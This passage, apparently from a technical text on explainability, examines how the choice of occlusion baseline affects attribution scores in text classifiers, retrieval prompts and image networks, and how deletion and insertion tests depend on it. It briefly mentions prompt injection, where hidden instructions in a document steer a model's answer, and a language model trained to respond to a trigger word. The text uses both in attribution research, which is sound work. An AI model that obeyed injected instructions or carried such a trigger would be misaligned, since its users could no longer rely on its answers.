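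Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, object that erasure can measure grammar. They imagine a classifier that rates every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting a word often makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the rating, so many words score high whatever they mean. In a negative review, the rating stays negative when a deletion breaks the grammar, so even the harshest words can score zero.

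One remedy is to draw 100 substitutes for each word from BERT and average the classifier's outputs. In one example, a sentiment classifier correctly rated "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. "Forced" received a high attribution score when it was replaced with BERT's substitutes, but not when it was deleted or replaced with the unknown-word token. Some substitutes, such as "cold", left the rating negative, but "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful" made it positive.

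The high score therefore depends on the strength of "beautiful" as well as on "forced". Deleting "forced" shows that the rest of the sentence is negative enough without it, and replacing it shows that a complimentary word in its place could have outweighed the rest.

Substitution scores correlated with deletion scores at 0.60 for judging whether one sentence implies another, 0.52 for classifying sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last correlation is probably low because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the output should change. Harbecke and Alt point out that there is no general test of explanation methods, and low agreement alone doesn't show which method is better.

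They also propose reporting the standard deviation of the outputs across substitutes, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, whatever word is there. In the invented example, the standard deviation is 0.42 for "not" and 0.30 for "good", although "good" has the higher average score.

### Averaging over a whole vocabulary

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, also use BERT but compute the average over its vocabulary instead of sampling:

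average output without word i = sum over substitutes w of p(w | the other words) × f(sentence with w in position i)

They then compare log-odds, as Zintgraf and colleagues did for images. In their opening example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, so the comma scores 2.5 in log-odds, more than a word whose replacement lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it barely affects the average.

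On film reviews, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with Kim and colleagues' method and 0.175 with padding. In positive reviews, 72 percent of the words labelled positive were among the ten highest-scoring words, compared with 64 percent for padding. Kim and colleagues also replaced words in order, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. The areas were 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. These differences are small, and the test may favour their method because both use replacements from BERT.

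Neutral words get low scores partly because BERT can usually guess a word such as "the" from its context, so it often puts the same word back. Any conditional replacement has this effect.

The scores also depend on the language model. "Film" and "movie" are easy to guess in film reviews. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on the reviews, the scores in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 for "film" and from 0.631 to 0.321 for "movie", although the classifier hadn't changed.

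BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so averaging over all of them as substitutes takes a lot of computation. Skipping substitutes with a probability below 0.00001 left 791 per word on average and hardly changed the scores. A five-word sentence would still take about 4,000 model runs, compared with six for deletion. Raising the cutoff to 0.001 left an average of 33 substitutes per word, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full calculation.

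### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual objection to mask tokens, that they create out-of-distribution inputs, is too weak. For a particular trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the word. How the model would have reacted if it had seen masks in training is a question about a different model.

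Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but training doesn't determine the output for a symbol that never appears in training. That output therefore depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the settings of the training program.

They illustrate this with a classifier trained to rate single words. Masking the only word always gives the same input, a lone mask token, so every score is f(word) − f(mask). Suppose two training runs produce the same outputs for every real word, including a 0.6 probability that "decent" is positive, but one gives the mask 0.3 and the other 0.8. "Decent" then scores +0.3 in the first run and −0.2 in the second. The ranking of words by score is the same in both runs, but in longer sentences the mask's effect on the output can vary with its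 position, so the ranking can change too.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on two tasks with ten random seeds each, removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the mask token. An all-zero embedding was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask.

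Averaging over a language model's substitutes was often more than ten points worse than the best method, which is surprising for a method designed to produce realistic text. This may be because so much text was missing. A language model filling in half of a review can easily change the opinion the review expresses, so accuracy can fall even if the new text looks normal. The result is weak evidence about replacing one word at a time.

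Their remedy is to include masked text in the training data. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on text with missing tokens improved by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

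The training also made it harder for Hase and colleagues to find words whose removal lowers the model's confidence. When they searched at random, confidence fell by up to 24 points less than in normally trained models. They conclude that strange inputs make it too easy to push a model's confidence to an extreme, so explanations of normally trained models may seem impressive partly because of the masks.

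As with retraining on altered images, the scores then describe a new model. The added examples also lack at least half of their tokens, while occlusion removes only one word, so the training inputs don't quite match the ones used for occlusion. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this training removes all influence of the random seed. It still seems the best choice for someone who plans to train a text classifier anyway and wants to explain it later.

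### A symbol the model has never seen

Badger (2022) gives the opposite advice in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*. He feeds table rows to small networks as strings of characters, and recommends occluding with a character that doesn't occur in the original data so that the replacement adds no unwanted information.

This avoids using an ordinary value as the baseline, but an unfamiliar symbol isn't neutral. In Badger's encoding, each character is a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own slot. If a slot is always 0 in training, the gradient for the weights attached to it is also 0, so ordinary gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values. Occluding with that character adds these random values to the network's calculations, which is the accident that Hase and colleagues describe.

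This matters less when the real effect is large. Badger tested a network on a target equal to ten times one column, and a combination of occlusion and gradient scores usually gave the highest importance to the right characters. For smaller effects, a list of all zeros would be safer, because it multiplies every weight by zero. Badger found that such a list worked about as well as a special character for marking missing entries. A symbol that appears at random places in training is better still, because the model can learn that it carries no information.

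### Leaving documents out of a prompt

Large language models often answer questions from documents that a search system has added to the prompt. Users may want to know which of these sources an answer rests on, and the usual method is leave-one-out, which is occlusion with a sentence, paragraph or document as the feature:

score of source i = log p(answer | question, all sources) − log p(answer | question, all sources except i)

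The analyst supplies the original answer, rather than having the model write a new one, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If leaving out a sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.06, the sentence scores log(10), or about 2.3.

Methods for single words differ in how they measure a word's effect on the answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) averages the effect over the answer's tokens and takes the absolute value, so a word that made the answer less likely counts the same as one that made it more likely. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answer's probability given the whole prompt with its probability given only the other tokens.

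Methods that remove whole sentences usually delete them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the tokens and mentions a placeholder as an alternative. Deleting a sentence should cause less trouble than deleting a single word, because a document with one sentence missing is usually still readable. But it can leave a "she" or "this method" with nothing to refer to.

Scoring every source takes one model run per source, plus one on the full prompt. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts. It reuses calculations for the part of the prompt before the deleted source, which halves the work. It also scores whole paragraphs first, then examines sentences only in the highest-scoring ones, and it uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster for models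 with about 70 billion parameters.

The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on one question-answering dataset, but the assumption can fail if the same fact appears twice in a paragraph.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, and they prove that no method in their setting can do fundamentally better. The result requires the coefficients of a Taylor expansion of the model's output to meet a stability condition. They found evidence of such stability in experiments, but tested the algorithm only on a small retrieval task.

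### When two documents contain the same fact

Documents retrieved for one question often overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes. When two documents contain the same information, leave-one-out gives little credit to either, as occlusion does whenever either of two features is enough on its own. Shapley values would split the credit between them. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values as its reference for good attribution, but computing them exactly is feasible only for a few documents.

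Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave out random sets of sentences, an approach like LIME's. Their linear model predicts the log-odds of the original answer and gives most sentences a weight of zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. A quarter of the random sets leave out both copies of a repeated fact, so both copies can get credit.

In tests on three datasets, 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out overall. The method also gave injected text the highest score in more than 95 percent of prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document to control the model's answer. That is strong evidence that the method works for sources with a large effect that nothing else in the prompt duplicates.

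### What the model already knows

Deleting a document from the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how much this matters by training three models further on texts about computer security. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages in a prompt before and after this training. Agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means they are identical. The three methods based on the answer's probability also gave lower scores after the training.

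The lower score is correct for occlusion, because once the model has memorised a fact, its answer no longer depends on the passage. As with the duplicated column, the information is available in two places, but here the second copy is in the model's weights, where no change to the prompt can remove it. Trinh and colleagues consider the lower score a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score, but the mistake is to treat a low score as proof that the passage is irrelevant.

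The scores also don't show whether a fact came from the prompt or from the model's memory. Trinh and colleagues built prompts from three passages the models had trained on and three they hadn't, and adapted each method to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A cited source can support a claim without having caused the model to make it, a distinction that *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) also draws. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the model the question again. If the model gave the new number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the old one, it had answered from memory. Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory, and in the four larger models at least 89 percent of those claims still carried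 a citation.

Leave-one-out scores were poor at identifying claims that a model made from memory rather than from the passages it was given. Given one claim of each kind, the scores ranked the pair correctly 54 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model. The ContextCite method did so 51 percent of the time on the one model tested. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages did better, at 79 percent on average. The evidence comes from open models with up to 14 billion parameters, because closed frontier models don't expose the probabilities that these methods need.

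Abbas and colleagues explain that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, while changing the date makes the passage contradict the model's memory, so the model has to follow one or the other. The two edits are in effect different baselines for the same document.

With a contradictory baseline, the result also depends on which false value is chosen. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the share of claims from memory was 4.6 percent when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2 percent at 18 to 40 years and 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years. The replacement must also be complete. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original date there. This roughly doubled the share of claims that seemed to come from memory.

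## Testing attribution scores when the test needs a baseline too

Several of the comparisons so far graded attribution maps by removing the highest-scoring features and tracking the model's output. Researchers rely on such tests because they rarely know which features a trained model really uses, so they have no correct map for comparison. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two standard versions for images. The deletion test works like this:

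1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace a small share of them with a filler, starting at the top of the ranking. Run the model and note the probability of the category.
3. Repeat until the whole image is filler.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with one map and from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0 with another, the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the first map scores better. The insertion test starts with an image that is all filler and restores the original pixels, highest score first. A large area is good in this test.

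Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that didn't rely on people marking the object in each photograph. Their tests still depend on a filler, and they chose a different one for each test. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the photograph, because the classifier might mistake an oval region restored on a plain canvas for a balloon. They note that every method scores higher with blur, but higher scores don't show that the test ranks the methods correctly. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings.

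### Why a matching baseline wins

In a linear model, replacing feature i with its baseline lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is its occlusion score. Each replacement lowers the rest of the deletion curve, so a drop reduces the area under the curve more if it comes earlier. The area is therefore smallest when features are replaced in descending order of occlusion score, computed with the test's own baseline.

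When the deletion test uses a baseline of zero, removing feature i from a linear model lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. Picard and colleagues show that occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and RISE all rank the features of a linear model by wᵢxᵢ when they also use zero, so they get the best possible deletion score. The plain gradient ranks features by wᵢ, which generally gives a different order and a worse score.

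Now suppose the test adds random noise to each feature, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. The noise averages ½, so it changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. If the weights are positive, ranking the features by the plain gradient now puts the largest average changes first. The earlier model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at (4, 2) shows the reversal:

| What the test does | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ | Outputs with x₁ first | Outputs with x₂ first | Order with the larger early change |
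|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces with (0, 0) | −8 | −6 | 14, 6, 0 | 14, 8, 0 | x₁ first |
| Replaces with (3, 0) | −2 | −6 | 14, 12, 6 | 14, 8, 6 | x₂ first |
| Adds noise | +1 | +1.5 | 14, 15, 16.5 | 14, 15.5, 16.5 | x₂ first |

Picard and colleagues say the gradient order gives the smallest deletion area under this noise, but they have the sign wrong. The noise raises the output when the weight is positive, so the gradient order gives the largest area. Their conclusion holds if the weights are positive and the test measures the size of the change, or if the test subtracts the noise instead of adding it.

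The result also depends on adding noise to the original value. If noise replaces the value, as in their experiments, the average drop is wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), and occlusion with a baseline of ½ scores best.

Running both the deletion and insertion tests with the same baseline doesn't solve the problem. In a linear model, inserting feature i adds back the wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) that deleting it removes, so the order that scores best on deletion also scores best on insertion.

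In a network with interactions, the circularity is exact only for the first removal. If the test and the occlusion map use the same patches and filler, the highest-scoring patch causes the largest first drop by definition. After that, each patch's effect depends on which others are already missing. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly says that for language models, Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing features, should in theory be the upper bound on these tests. That seems too strong for a whole curve, because effects measured one at a time don't determine the best order for removing many features.

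Other methods are, by design, similar to the tests used to evaluate them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its attribution maps with an objective tied to deletion and insertion, so it adds other tests to check that its good results are not an artefact of that objective.

### Eleven fillers, one network

Picard and colleagues tested how much the filler matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then repeated the tests with 11 fillers. These included zeros, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the photograph with part of its frequency content scrambled.

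The ranking of the methods under deletion changed so much with the filler that Picard and colleagues consider the test unreliable for comparing them. Someone who wanted to promote a particular method could look for a filler that favors it.

Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but Picard and colleagues found a likely reason that has little to do with accuracy. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data.

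Insertion starts from pure filler, so a method scores well if restoring its first few regions makes the image resemble the network's training data. Much the same methods may do this best with every filler, which would explain the stable ranking. A stable ranking can still be wrong if it mainly reflects how the network handles images unlike its training data.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for the same reason, since deletion starts from the real photograph. The paper also found that different kinds of map do well on the two tests. As its maps became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Deletion guided by a concentrated map removes the key region quickly, while insertion guided by a more spread-out map restores useful context along with that region.

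Insertion may be less stable on other networks. Picard and colleagues tested a vision transformer with nine fillers and found that deletion was as unreliable as before and that insertion depended more on the filler than it had on ResNet-50.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues argue that a good filler for these tests should remove the information in a region and keep the image realistic for the model. They measured removal by how far the network's raw scores shrank. None of the existing fillers did both well, and those that removed more information moved the images further from the training data. The measures may create part of this trade-off, because an unfamiliar filler can shrink the raw scores even when the information is still there.

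Some fillers are not neutral even on their own. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images made entirely of filler, it confidently assigned some of them to particular categories. The deletion curve ends at an all-filler image, and the insertion curve starts from one.

Filling masked regions with generated content creates a different problem, because two very different attribution maps can get the same deletion score. In one example, Picard and colleagues masked randomly scattered pixels in one copy of a photograph and more structured regions in another, and a diffusion model reconstructed nearly the same picture from both.

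Their solution is to search for a separate baseline image for each network, one that makes all the inputs to the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's constants affect the output. To keep the image from looking too artificial, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns appear. The images they made for nine networks looked very different from one another.

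This baseline gave a better trade-off than the existing fillers. But the search may not find the best image. Also, an image that produces zeros as a whole may not be neutral when a patch of it appears inside a photograph. The better trade-off also doesn't show that the baseline ranks attribution methods correctly, because nobody knows the correct ranking for ResNet-50.

### Forty ways to run the same test

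*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combined five fillers, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 occlusion strategies, and used each one to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 photographs. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings. Removing the least important first, where a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible, produced 23.

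In one of their examples, Integrated Gradients came either first or last of three methods. The others were the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network to the pixels:

| Filler | Patches removed first | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Most important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |
| Patches from training images | Least important | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
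| Diffusion model | Most important | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least important | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

To compare the strategies themselves, Blücher and colleagues removed patches in random order and averaged the probability of the original category over the whole curve. A high average means the model can still classify the image from what remains. The choice of filler affected this average most, followed by the number of patches, the network and the shape of the patches. The diffusion model gave the highest averages. On a vision transformer, the diffusion model's curve closely matched the curve from leaving the patches out, which is some evidence that the network treats the diffusion model's fillings as neutral.

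The same filler can reduce one network's accuracy much more than another's. The two versions of ResNet-50 share an architecture, but one was much better at recognising photographs with constant-colour patches, probably because its training included heavily altered images. With the strategies that reduced accuracy most, a random order scored better than established attribution methods.

### Combining the two ends of the ranking

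The random-order average limits how far each test's result can differ from it. If the average is 0.2, removing the most important patches first can lower it by at most 0.2, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.8. If it is 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Harsh fillers produce a low random-order average, so they leave little room to distinguish methods when the most important patches are removed first. Mild fillers have the same problem when the least important patches are removed first.

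Blücher and colleagues combine the two directions in a measure called symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = area when removing the least important first − area when removing the most important first

The random-order average cancels out of SRG, so random scores get an SRG of about zero with any filler. When both tests use the same filler, SRG equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, because removing the least important patches first produces the same images as inserting the most important patches first, but in reverse order.

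With SRG, the 40 strategies produced only seven rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. LRP's result also varied less across the strategies, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate measures.

But SRG still depends on the baseline, even though the random-order average cancels. In the linear example with a baseline of (0, 0), the ranking that puts x₁ first has an SRG of (14 + 8 + 0)/3 − (14 + 6 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, and the opposite ranking has −0.67. With a baseline of (3, 0), the ranking with x₁ first gets −1.33 and the opposite one gets +1.33. Changing the baseline therefore reverses which ranking scores higher, just as it does in the deletion test.

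Picard and colleagues also tested SRG in practice, using 12 attribution methods and ten fillers, and report that it was as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues got steadier rankings because they hadn't tried fillers that remove a lot of information. That may be only part of the reason, since the patches from training images lowered the network's confidence steeply. Picard and colleagues also compared more methods, which leaves more pairs that can swap places in the ranking. SRG seems a clear improvement when the main problem is how harsh a filler is, but a ranking based on one filler still needs checking with others.

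### How much does matching help?

Blücher and colleagues also measured the advantage of using the same filler for the scores and the test. They calculated Shapley values for 25 patches with each of four fillers, then tested each set of scores with all four. The scores that used the same filler as the test came first in three of the four tests and were only 0.0015 behind in the other.

For the comparison with other methods, the test filler was a simple program that spreads the surrounding colours into the gap:

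| Attribution method | Filler used for the scores | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Same as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | Average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | None | 0.35 |
| Prediction difference analysis | Same as the test | 0.33 |

Matching the filler improved the Shapley values' result by 0.07, but they beat the other methods even without it. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring, and matching doesn't guarantee a win, since prediction difference analysis, a form of occlusion, had a matching filler and still came last of these methods. Its scores come from removing one patch at a time, while the test removes more and more patches together. However, 0.07 is more than three times the gap between LRP and prediction difference analysis, so matching could easily decide a close comparison.

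Researchers have since used SRG or the same difference in other settings. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) used it because the one-sided tests rank explanations inconsistently when the filler changes. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applied it to language models by removing tokens from a prompt.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compared its own method, BiCAM, with an earlier one, AGCAM, by replacing image patches with zeros. On ImageNet, AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were replaced first, with an area of 0.161 against 0.165. BiCAM did better on the measure that combines both directions, scoring 0.382 against 0.369.

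Many comparisons still use a single filler. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both deletion and insertion. *MambaLIFT* (2026) fixes the average colour as its main filler before the final evaluation, then repeats the test with blur on the same attribution maps. Fixing the filler in advance stops researchers from picking the one that gives the most flattering result, and repeating the test with a second filler gives some idea of whether the conclusion depends on the first.

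### A network with a known answer

None of these comparisons can show which filler gives the right ranking, because the right ranking is unknown. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by setting a network's weights by hand.

A trained network may ignore features it was supposed to learn, so designing only the data isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with an object in the centre and another near the edge. It classified both images perfectly. When they showed it the objects separately, it was right every time on the edge objects but did no better than chance on the central ones.

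In the main experiment, each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark background of RGB value (20, 20, 20). The network has to identify the most common patch colour. For each colour, it checks whether a pixel's red, green and blue values exactly match that colour's, adds up the matches and subtracts two. Negative results become zero, so only a pixel with all three matches counts. Later layers count the pixels of each colour.

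Under this design, the correct attribution is +1 for each pixel of the winning colour, −1 for each pixel of a rival colour, and 0 for each background pixel.

Zhang and colleagues also designed the network to imitate the erratic way trained networks can respond to unfamiliar inputs. Any colour other than the four patch colours and the background activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers.

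An F1 score then measured how well each attribution map matched the correct one. It combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant pixels that the attribution covers. A method had to reach 0.5 to pass. Occlusion passed when its baseline was the true background colour, but failed when its baseline was black, and so did Integrated Gradients.

Black (0, 0, 0) looks almost the same as the background to a person. Replacing a background pixel with the true background changes nothing, so the pixel correctly scores zero. Replacing it with black, a colour unfamiliar to the network, activates the random channels, so an irrelevant pixel can get a high score. Without those channels, black would work as well as the true background in this network, because the colour detectors would ignore both.

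### Checking the tests against the truth

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct attributions, they could also check how well three common tests rank attribution methods. They ranked eight methods by F1 score and compared this ranking with those from deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the scores of random groups of pixels predict the change in output when those pixels are removed. All three tests replaced removed pixels with black. The rankings were compared by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

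The published correlations don't match the rankings in the paper's appendix, so the table also shows the values that the standard formula gives for those rankings:

| Network | Source of the correlation | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic on unseen colours | Published | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Not erratic | Published | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Erratic on unseen colours | Recalculated | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
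| Not erratic | Recalculated | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

In both versions, all three tests agreed better with the truth when the network wasn't erratic. Insertion did worst on the erratic network, which makes sense because it starts with an all-black image, so nearly every pixel activates the random channels.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the difference between the rows can't be attributed entirely to the erratic behaviour. The F1 ranking uses only pixels of the winning colour for the erratic network, but all the relevant pixels for the second network. According to one passage in the appendix, the second network also still reacts to unseen colours.

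In another experiment, the background was black, so the filler was correct. The network counted white pixels and gave the remainder after division by 30. The correlations rose to 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-n. However, Zhang and colleagues adapted the tests to this task by removing or restoring one pixel at a time and counting the steps at which the output changed. That amounts to counting white pixels, which is also how they defined the ground truth, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

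### How far can a hand-built network stand for a trained one?

Zhang and colleagues claim only that one failure disproves that a method works on every network of a certain kind, and that a pass doesn't show it will work on other networks. They acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they didn't test transformers or data other than images.

The simulated weakness is also unusually abrupt. Changing a background pixel from (20, 20, 20) to (20, 20, 21) activates all the extra channels, but such a change would rarely affect a trained photograph classifier. The experiment therefore shows how a nearly invisible error in the baseline can ruin an occlusion map, but not how often this happens in practice. Real networks can also be trained on masked images, as Jain and colleagues did, so that their training data includes the filler.

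*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-built and trained networks. In one task, some features cancel the effect of others. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug to reduce fever. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on trained ones. An estimate of the Shapley values had similar errors on both, at 0.055 and 0.068 respectively.

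Lee and colleagues suspect that the cancellation in their hand-built network pushes the gradients to zero, so neither feature gets credit, and that a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons. So a failure can come from how someone built the network. On most of the other tasks, though, attribution errors were larger on the trained networks, probably because those networks hadn't learned the intended rule perfectly.

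They also tried a compromise for text, training an existing language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. On a version trained to respond very reliably, occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, scored a perfect 1.000, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. On a less reliable version, occlusion still came first but scored only 0.078. The perfect score is good evidence that occlusion can find a single decisive word, which is an easy case because no other word can replace it.

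Even a network with known weights doesn't have one correct set of scores for every purpose. Lee and colleagues derived most of their correct answers by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, and Zhang and colleagues defined theirs relative to the background colour.

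## Choosing and reporting a baseline in practice

Attribution software often supplies a default baseline if the analyst doesn't set one. Captum's occlusion function, for example, uses zero for every feature. In a photograph normalised in the usual way, zero represents the training data's average grey, while in an unscaled table it can represent an income of zero. Captum has no default window size, but its default stride is one pixel. With a 16-pixel window on a 224-by-224 image, a stride of one requires 43,681 altered images, compared with 729 at the eight-pixel stride used earlier.

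MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* function fills the square with the input image's average for each colour channel, so the baseline changes from one image to the next. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 1 and the pixel's value is 0.5. The pixel scores −0.3 in a snowy photograph with an average of 0.8, and +0.2 in a dark one with an average of 0.3. The default square is large, spanning 20 percent of the image's width and height, or 45 pixels on a 224-pixel image.

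SHAP, the Python library for Shapley values, has no single default baseline. Its general-purpose tool, KernelExplainer, requires a background dataset, and a background of all zeros amounts to a zero baseline. Since version 0.47, the tool has kept only ten features by default. In a table with 20 columns, the other ten therefore get a score of zero, even if the model uses them.

TreeExplainer, SHAP's tool for models built from decision trees, uses marginal replacement if the user supplies a background. Otherwise, it follows the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

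The two can differ a lot. Suppose a tree first asks whether an applicant has a job, then whether an employed applicant's income is high. It predicts a default risk of 10 percent for employed applicants with a high income and 30 percent for those with a low one. Half of all applicants have a high income, but three quarters of the employed ones do. For an employed applicant with a high income, removing income alone gives:

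- with all applicants as the background: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 percent, so income scores −10 points
- with the stored branch counts: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 percent, so income scores −5 points

For tabular data, SHAP's standard background component keeps at most 100 rows by default. An analyst who passes 10,000 rows without raising this limit gets an average over a sample of 100, which was too few for stable rankings on one of the credit datasets described earlier. For images, SHAP users must choose supplied pixel values, blur or one of two simple inpainting methods.

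### Working through one prediction

A deliberate choice takes five steps:

1. State the comparison in a sentence.
2. List baselines that express it, before computing any scores.
3. Run the model on each baseline and look at the output.
4. Compute the scores under each baseline.
5. Separate the findings that hold under all of them from those that depend on one.

Suppose a model predicts a house's monthly heating energy in kilowatt-hours (kWh) from its floor area A in square metres, thermostat setting T in degrees Celsius, insulation thickness I in centimetres and number of occupants P:

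f = 0.5 × A × (T − 10) − 20 × I + 40 × P

For a 120-square-metre house with a thermostat at 22 degrees, 10 centimetres of insulation and two occupants, the model predicts 720 − 200 + 80 = 600 kWh. The owner asks why the model predicts more for this house than for others on the street.

Three baselines express that comparison: the street's average values, the house next door, and the house whose prediction is the median for the street. The table adds zero, which Captum would use by default:

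| Baseline | Area | Thermostat | Insulation | Occupants | Output at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street average | 105 | 20 | 13 | 3 | 385 |
| House next door | 120 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 540 |
| Median house | 90 | 21 | 11 | 3 | 395 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three outputs are below 600, so each of those baselines fits a question about why the prediction is higher. If a baseline had given an output of 650, the question would have been why the prediction is lower.

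A zero baseline also passes this check, since no house and no heating seems a neutral starting point. But occlusion never uses the fully replaced input, so the analyst should also look at the outputs with one feature replaced. Setting only the thermostat to zero gives −720 kWh, which is impossible. With the three neighbour baselines, the outputs with one feature replaced all lie between 420 and 680 kWh.

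The occlusion scores are:

| Feature | Street average | House next door | Median house | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 90 | 0 | 180 | 720 |
| Thermostat | 120 | 180 | 60 | 1,320 |
| Insulation | 60 | −40 | 20 | −200 |
| Occupants | −40 | −80 | −40 | 80 |

Under all three neighbour baselines, the thermostat raises the prediction and has one of the two largest scores, while the small number of occupants lowers the prediction. The owner can rely on these two findings for these comparisons, but compared with a neighbour whose thermostat is set to 23 degrees, the owner's thermostat would lower the prediction.

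Floor area is the main reason this house's prediction is higher than the median house's, but it explains none of the difference from the house next door, which is the same size. Insulation's score changes sign between the two baselines because this house has less insulation than the street average and more than the house next door. Both scores are correct, and the owner may well want to know both.

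### Measuring agreement

With four features, an analyst can compare the columns by eye. For larger tables, three measures help:

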